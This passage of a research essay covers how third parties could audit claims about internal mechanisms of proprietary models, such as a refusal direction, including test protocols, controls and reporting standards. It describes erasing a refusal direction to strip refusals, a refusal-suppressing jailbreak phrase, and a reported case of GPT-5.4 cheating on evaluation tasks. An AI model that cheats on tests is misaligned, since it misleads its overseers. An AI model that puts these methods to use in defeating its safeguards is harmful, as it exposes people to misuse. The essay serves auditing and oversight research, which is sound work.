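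An auditor might want to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If she can only query the model, she can show only that it treated conservatives and liberals alike on the prompts she tried. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

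The example is weaker if the classifier succeeds, which seems likely for any model that follows a conversation well. The auditor would then have to steer the model to find out whether the user's politics affect its answers, so white-box access is most valuable when it includes permission to change activations.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't remove the security objection, because an auditor who receives certain combinations of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the model's parameters. They want developers to be able to object to particular requests and someone else to decide who is right. One design they discuss, a flexible query API, gives auditors full access to mock versions of the model and data. Auditors write and debug their tests on these, then submit them to run on the real ones.

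Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for secure rooms at the developer's offices. The agency employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They also note that financial auditors handle secrets under confidentiality clauses and laws on conflicts of interest. Auditors may even pose less risk than employees, because AI companies regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors. But Casper and colleagues concede that, without outside legal structures, a company may find it harder to make auditors follow its rules.

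METR's own experience supports the security objection. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses. Its embedded staff lower this risk by using the developer's laptops and offices, so confidential data can stay on the developer's systems.

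One objection to third-party checks is that they take a long time. METR's review of the sabotage report took about ten weeks, and its study of Anthropic's research speed took about eleven. A test of one mechanism should take much less time because its scope is much narrower.

### Testing a mechanism claim without releasing the weights

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A claim about a mechanism can be much more precise than a claim about overall risk. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether Claude has a refusal direction. The test could go as follows:

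1. The outsider writes down the claim, the code, the grading rule and the threshold for success. She tries the code on Llama, where it should find a refusal direction, and publishes the plan.
2. Anthropic agrees to let the third party publish the result whatever it is, and names the exact version of Claude.
3. The third party, working on Anthropic's machines, uses one set of prompts to compute the direction and choose the layer.
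4. The outsider then sends the third party a second set of prompts that Anthropic has never seen, half harmful and half harmless.
5. The third party erases the direction on the harmful prompts and adds it on the harmless ones, then does the same with control directions that the outsider has specified.
6. It publishes the number of refusals in each condition. The direction, the activations and the weights stay at Anthropic.

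The outsider doesn't know how long Claude's vectors are, so she can't send the control directions as lists of numbers, but she can send instructions for making them. The simplest is to generate random vectors of the same length as the refusal direction. A tougher control is to shuffle the labels for which prompts Claude refused and which it answered, then subtract the averages as before. The resulting direction is built from real activations but should have nothing to do with refusal. She could also ask for directions between unrelated topics, such as cooking and sport.

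Controls let readers estimate how often the test would succeed by chance. If the supposed refusal direction were no different from 99 controls, it would have the largest effect of the 100 only 1% of the time. If the test requires it to come first, and would detect a real refusal direction 80% of the time, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.01 = 80, compared with 4 for the illustrative check used earlier. That raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.99. The calculation depends on the quality of the controls, and random vectors alone may be too easy to beat because they rarely line up with the directions the model uses.

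At that point, most of the remaining doubt is about the people. If there is a 2% chance that the third party would report a success whatever the truth, perhaps because Anthropic gave it the wrong model, the earlier formula for $d$ gives

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02}{0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02} \approx 27$$

and the posterior falls to 0.96. Adding more controls would help little. It would be better to make sure that the model is the right one, for example by comparing its answers with those of the public API, though filters and hidden prompts could complicate the comparison.

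A failure would lower the probability from the prior of 0.5 to about 0.17, assuming the same error rates and ignoring the 2%. Under the agreement in step 2, Anthropic could not withhold that result, so the outsider would not have to guess what Anthropic's silence meant.

This design answers much of the security objection because it releases so little information. With 100 directions and 200 prompts, a complete list of which answers were refusals would take up about 2.5 kilobytes, while a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Anthropic might still object that thieves could learn from a positive result which safeguard to attack, but anyone capable of stealing the weights has probably read about the refusal direction in open models.

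People have already tried some parts of this test, mostly for other purposes.

| Part of the test | Status | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator writes precise assertions for the developer to confirm | Tried | METR's checklists for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| A third party works on the developer's systems | Tried | METR at Anthropic |
| The third party can publish without approval | Agreed, subject to redactions | METR at Anthropic |
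| The outsider fixes the method in advance | Tried in medicine, by the companies themselves | Drug trials registered with the FDA |
| Auditors develop a test on a mock model and submit it to run on the real one | Proposed | The flexible query API that Casper and colleagues discuss |
| The outsider supplies unseen prompts and control directions for a mechanism test | Proposed; apparently untried on a proprietary model | None |
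| The third party reads and changes a proprietary model's activations | Proposed; no confirmed case among METR's reviews | None |

Finding a suitable third party may be harder than designing the test. METR has the access, but its published reviews are about capabilities and risk, so it might need to bring in interpretability researchers. Another developer would have the skills, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to give a competitor access to its activations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025 with some safeguards relaxed, but those were tests of behaviour. A university group could do the work under the same terms as METR's embedded staff if Anthropic agreed to admit it and let it run code on Claude's activations.

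## What a report of a cross-model check should contain

Suppose a developer wants to publish an internal check in a form that outsiders can use. It could borrow from five existing proposals, though none of them covers a developer that looks for an open-model finding in its own system:

- Chlenski and colleagues want researchers to agree on a way of measuring how well an open model stands in for a closed one.
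- Michaelov and colleagues wrote a checklist for research papers that make general claims about language models.
- STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists what a developer should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.
- *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they reveal about their flagship models.
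- OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends what outside evaluators should put in their reports.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then compared STREAM with what three developers had published.

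| Proposal | Who issued it | Does it bind anyone? | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement convention | Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta | No | They call it a first proposal and report no uptake |
| Checklist for papers | Michaelov and colleagues, mostly at US universities | Only if a journal or conference requires it | They name no venue that does |
| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | No | Three reports that predate it met parts of it |
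| Transparency index | A team that includes Stanford researchers | No | Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in 2025 |
| Playbook for outside evaluations | OpenAI | No | OpenAI gives no figures |

### The claim and the model

OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators state which claim a test is meant to support. It describes three kinds: that a model can do something, that a safeguard withstands attack, and that one model does better than another. "Claude has a refusal direction" fits none of these, and a footnote leaves open how to evaluate claims about misalignment or a model's tendencies. A developer that writes "holds" should still follow this advice and specify whether it means the behaviour, the response to an intervention, the direction or the circuit.

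Under Chlenski and colleagues' principle of least privilege, a test of whether a finding carries over should require no more access to the closed model than is needed to check the claim. If OpenAI claims only that a GPT model refuses the same innocent questions as Llama, it can publish the questions and let anyone try them. Only a stronger claim, such as one about a direction in the model's activations, would justify a request for those activations.

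They also think a measure of agreement should be tied to a particular dataset. A statement that two models "agree" means little unless the test is named, because median prediction fidelity across all their pairs of models was 0.718 on the BoolQ questions but only 0.224 on WinoGrande, where the model works out which of two things a sentence refers to.

Michaelov and colleagues' checklist has three questions, each with space for a justification. Does the paper make general claims about the outputs, activations or mechanisms of a model? Can readers identify that model, rely on it to stay the same, and access it to validate the result? Does the paper give enough information about the model to support its claims? Researchers studying a model that is available only through an app or an API would generally have to answer no to the question about access and defend that answer in the text.

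The checklist covers only models "trained by anyone other than the authors", so researchers writing about a model they trained can skip the remaining questions. Read literally, this exempts an Anthropic team writing about Claude, even though that team could answer the questions better than anyone else. A version for internal checks would have to drop this exception.

Even then, enforcement would be a problem, because a developer can put its confirmation in a system card or a blog post, which no outside reviewer can reject. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat unjustified claims about closed models as grounds for rejecting a paper, and they suggest that editors and conference chairs require the checklist. The only existing policy they know of comes from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to computational linguistics conferences and advises reviewers not to ask for closed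 models as baselines.

### Effects without baselines

Jacopin used open models to test Anthropic's claim about rhyme planning. He had to guess how strongly to steer, because Anthropic had not published the steering strength. It also had not published the probability of the injected word without steering, and its figures were interactive graphics without a table of numbers. Jacopin tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100. The table shows the best result for five of his seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

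| Model | Best strength | Probability of the injected word before steering | After steering | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 0.000000048 | 0.482 | 10 million times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 0.0000011 | 0.853 | 806,000 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller transcoder | 25 | 0.00000027 | 0.009 | 34,000 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B, larger transcoder | 1 | 0.000000029 | 0.0000045 | 157 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 0.00000011 | 0.0000018 | 16 times |

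No single steering strength works for every row. In the fourth row, the effect shrank as Jacopin steered harder, so someone who copied the strength that worked for Llama would have underestimated the effect. The choice of feature mattered even more. In the third row, the increase was only 3.5 times until he replaced the injected feature with one that matched the target word more closely.

The last column is also a poor guide to what the model does. The word whose probability rose 157 times still has less than one chance in 200,000 of coming next. Jacopin recommends publishing the probability before and after steering, along with a measure of behaviour, such as how many of the model's lines end in the new word. Anthropic published a behavioural measure of this kind for 25 poems. It also disclosed that it found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems it examined, a failure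 of the kind that a one-line confirmation would leave out.

Reed and colleagues give two examples of how missing context can mislead readers of safety tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model suggested that o3 was no better at virology than the earlier o1, because both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question. When the test's creators asked for every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which showed that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

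A refusal experiment could understate or overstate a direction's effect. If the harmful prompts are all blatant, the model may refuse nearly all of them whatever the researcher does, and a real direction could look weak. If the developer reports that steering produced refusals on 60% of harmless prompts, the reader needs to know how often random directions did the same.

In the playbook, OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so OpenAI concludes that such a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Similarly, if refusals were still increasing at the highest steering strength the developer tried, the developer should say so.

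The report should also separate real successes from spurious ones. In another of OpenAI's examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of about 13 hours, then found that it had cheated on some of them and cut the estimate to about 6 hours. In a refusal experiment, a spurious success would be gibberish graded as a refusal.

Whether two models "attend to the same words" can depend on how attention is summarised. Chlenski and colleagues used the average, the maximum, and rollout, which follows attention from layer to layer. Within a single model, rollout was almost uncorrelated with the other two ($r^2$ of at most 0.054). Two researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about which words a model attends to without either making a mistake.

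### Reporting that a finding does not hold

A negative result needs an extra safeguard, because a broken test can also produce one. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) show how easily this can happen in *The Mask Is Not the Model*. They examined whether language models obey the rule that what a model computes for one token must not depend on any later token. A model that breaks this rule has access to part of the answer it is supposed to predict, which inflates its test scores.

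Their test runs the model twice, on inputs that differ only in the last token. The activations for every earlier token should be identical at every layer. If they differ, information is leaking backwards, and the leak begins at the first layer with a difference.

To check that the test worked, Kim and colleagues ran 24 trials per model, planting each of eight kinds of fault at three depths. In eight public models, the test traced all 192 planted faults to the right layer, and it found no leaks without the planted faults.

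The test also found no leaks in three Falcon-H1 models, but it missed all 24 faults that Kim and colleagues planted in them. The models had not loaded properly and produced the same output for every input, so the test would have found no difference whether or not they leaked. Kim and colleagues therefore accept a clean verdict only if the test detects planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model. They list models that fail this check as "not audited", together with models they couldn't load.

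A positive control checks whether a test can detect a known effect. Suppose Anthropic announced that Claude has no refusal direction. Finding one in Llama with the same code would not rule out a fault in how the code connects to Claude. Anthropic could use that code, on the same copy of Claude, to look for a direction with an obvious effect, such as making the model answer in French. If adding that direction changed nothing, the failure to find a refusal direction would be weak evidence that Claude lacks one.

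A positive control can greatly change what an outsider should believe. In the earlier examples, a negative result from a check with 80% true positives and 20% false positives lowered a prior of 0.5 to 0.2. If there is also a 30% chance that the code was broken and would have found nothing in any model, the probability of a negative result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 when the mechanism is present and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 when it is absent. The outsider's probability that the mechanism is present then falls only to 0.44/(0.44 + 0.86), or 0.34. A successful control would rule out broken code and return her probability to 0.2.

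A good control should resemble what the developer is looking for, because a test can pass a control and still miss other things. Kim and colleagues ran their first tests on inputs of 48 tokens. They later found that Zamba2 and Nemotron-H leak, but only across the boundaries between the chunks in which they process text. These chunks are 256 and 128 tokens long, so no 48-token test could have revealed the leaks, however many planted faults it found. Similarly, a test that finds a direction for French may miss one for refusal, which may be much harder to find.

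Kim and colleagues couldn't meet their own requirement for every model, because the software for some of the models they tested later did not support planting faults. They describe the clean verdicts on those models as provisional. A developer with no suitable control could also call its clean verdict provisional.

Errors of this kind can also produce false positives. Jacopin found that some of his earlier code had read activations from the wrong place in the model. In that code's output, three rhyme features appeared active in Gemma, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. When he corrected the code, all three values were exactly zero.

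A developer that finds no effect should also state the smallest effect it could have detected, so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is. When Jacopin first steered at the newline and let the models write whole lines, he found no effect, but he collected only 20 lines per condition. He later calculated that this was too few to detect an effect on less than 40% of lines. After a reviewer asked about this, he repeated the experiment with 8,640 lines in total and again found no effect. This time he had enough lines to rule out effects larger than 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the model and transcoder.

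A check can also miss a mechanism by testing too small a piece of the model. SAEs often split one concept across many features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) identified 77 SAE features in the open model Mistral-7B that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to representing months accounted for only 28% of the activation in that group. A developer that switched off one such feature and saw no change could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent months. Developers should therefore report whether they tested a single SAE feature, a group of features or a direction computed from averages.

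Kim and colleagues argue that developers should publish certificates showing that their models satisfy the rule about later tokens, partly because outsiders often can't run the models. The argument is even stronger for proprietary models, which outsiders can't run at all. But readers would have to trust the certificate, so it should at least include the results of the controls.

### What developers disclose now

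Reed and colleagues examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. In most cases, two of the researchers independently judged each test against STREAM, and the whole group settled disagreements. They let the companies respond before finalising the results. STREAM didn't exist when the developers wrote these reports, so the results only show how closely ordinary practice already matched it.

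At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met far fewer. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these companies partly because they disclosed more than most, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its tests.

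No report included a sample prompt, a full description of how the developer got the best performance out of the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. All three would matter in an internal check. Without a sample prompt, a reader can't tell whether "harmful requests" means bomb recipes or rude jokes. If the developer didn't decide in advance what would count as failure, it could have called almost any result a success.

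The transparency index is much broader. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies scored, at around 75, 35 and 15 points out of 100, with IBM at the top. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may come from new criteria and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

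Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. If so, developers that already publish a lot would probably use a voluntary standard for internal checks the most. Readers would still benefit, since they could see which items other developers leave out.

### Seven items

The proposals and failures suggest a short list of items to report. Some come directly from a source, and others are inferences from the arguments about confirmation and silence.

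| Item | What the developer should state | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, whether customers use it, and which filters were active | Sources: STREAM, OpenAI, Michaelov and colleagues |
| Sense of "holds" | Behaviour, response to an intervention, direction or circuit, and what would have counted as failure | Partly from sources: OpenAI and STREAM for stating the claim and what would refute it; the four senses are inferred |
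| Method | How it found the mechanism, the prompts, the steering strength and the grading | Sources: Jacopin for strength, STREAM for grading |
| Effect size | Results before and after the intervention, the number of prompts, and the results for control directions | Sources: Jacopin, STREAM |
| Variants tried | How many layers, strengths and features it tried, and how it chose among them | Inferred from how picking the best of several attempts weakens a result |
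| Failures | Cases where the effect was absent; for a negative report, a positive control and the smallest detectable effect | Partly from sources: Kim and colleagues for the control, Jacopin for the smallest effect; listing the exceptions is inferred |
| What is withheld | Which details are missing, why, and whether an outsider has seen them | Partly from sources: STREAM accepts an outsider's word for missing details; the rest follows METR's tests for redactions |

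If a developer adds only one item to a bare confirmation, the effect size with controls would probably help most, because it shows whether the intervention had a larger effect than the controls did. The number of variants is the easiest to add, since it's a single number the team should already know.

### A confirmation, rewritten

The details of this example are all invented. A developer whose latest model is called Heron 4 writes in a blog post about safety, "We see the refusal direction in our own models too." A version that covers the whole list might read as follows.

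> We tested whether a single direction controls refusal in Heron 4 (version of 14 August 2026), the version customers use, with its input and output filters switched off. We decided beforehand that the finding would hold if erasing the direction removed at least half of refusals to harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse at least half of harmless ones. We did not test whether Heron 4 computes the direction as open models do. To find the direction, we subtracted the average activations on 200 requests the model answered from the average on 200 it refused. We tried 12 layers at three strengths each and used these same requests to choose the best of the 36 settings. We then ran that setting once on 150 new harmful requests and 150 new harmless ones. Erasing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 141 to 38, and adding it increased refusals of harmless requests from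 4 to 97. We also made 99 control directions by shuffling the labels on the original requests. The most effective of these reduced refusals of harmful requests to 129 and increased refusals of harmless ones to 11. Two people graded the answers and did not count gibberish as refusal. Erasing the direction had much less effect on requests about chemical weapons, reducing refusals from 30 out of 30 to 26. We do not know why. We are withholding the layer, the strength and the harmful requests because they could help someone who stole the weights. An outside reviewer has seen them and agrees that they do not affect our conclusion.

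The short version would lead most readers to believe that one direction controls refusal throughout the model. The long version shows that erasing the direction removed 73% of refusals overall but only 13% of refusals of requests about chemical weapons. For those requests, Heron 4 may rely on a different mechanism, or on the same one so strongly that erasing a single direction isn't enough. This difference would matter to someone deciding whether a stolen copy would be dangerous, or to a researcher choosing what to study next.

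The developer could also fit the most useful parts into two sentences: "In Heron 4, erasing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 25%, while the best of 99 controls cut them to 86%. We tried 36 settings, and the effect was weak for chemical weapons." This leaves out the version and the method but would still be a great improvement.

### Secrets, attackers and the cost of reporting

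Most of this detail wouldn't help a developer's competitors, though the developer might object that it would. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the number of refusals about how the developer built or trained Heron 4. They might learn something about the model's depth from the layer number, but the developer can withhold that number or give it as a fraction, such as 60% of the way through.

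Information about training is more sensitive, and training data is among the things companies disclose least, according to the transparency index. Michaelov and colleagues would ask for enough of this information to rule out other explanations of a model's behaviour. But under the principle of least privilege, a developer that claims only that a direction exists doesn't need to reveal its training data. It would need to if it claimed that a particular kind of data had produced the direction.

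The proposals treat confidential details differently. OpenAI's playbook makes its recommended details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't require developers to list what they omit, so a developer could follow it and still leave out almost everything. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM and a developer had withheld a detail as sensitive, they counted it as disclosed only if a third party had vouched for it. STREAM's rule is better because it lets the developer keep a detail secret but not decide alone that it doesn't matter. The rule is also harder to follow, since someone outside the company has to see the details, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows that an outsider's conclusion can rest mostly on evidence that readers never see.

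An attacker who has stolen the weights would learn little from confirmation of the refusal direction that isn't already in published work on open models. They would learn more from the list of failures, because it shows which refusals survive the method. In the Heron example, the list would probably discourage someone interested in chemical weapons, but a report that the method worked especially well on requests about them would encourage that person. A developer could reasonably give such results to a reviewer and publish only the overall figures.

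Some findings are riskier to publish because an attacker can exploit them using only the public app. Suppose outsiders discover that a certain phrase suppresses the refusal direction in Llama, and a developer confirms that the phrase also works on its own model. Publishing the phrase and its success rate would give attackers a jailbreak. The developer should fix the problem first and report the details afterwards, as software companies often do with security holes.

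The most serious worry is that a demanding standard would lead developers to say nothing. An employee who can mention a result on a podcast in ten seconds may not bother if he first has to run 99 controls and find a reviewer. Suppose a developer would have made fifteen casual confirmations but publishes only five full reports under the new standard. Suppose also that a casual confirmation raises outsiders' probability that a finding holds from 0.5 to 0.6, while a full report raises it to 0.94. A researcher looking for ideas might prefer the fifteen casual confirmations, but someone deciding whether a safeguard works should prefer the five reports, because a casually confirmed finding still has a 40% chance of not holding.

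Developers could label casual remarks as preliminary, as Anthropic already does with the notes in its Circuits Updates, and save the full list for claims that they want outsiders to rely on, such as those in a system card. Completing the list would also take less work than it seems for a developer that has done the experiment properly, since its records would already contain the version, settings, results and controls. If it has no controls to report, running them is part of finding out whether the claim is true.
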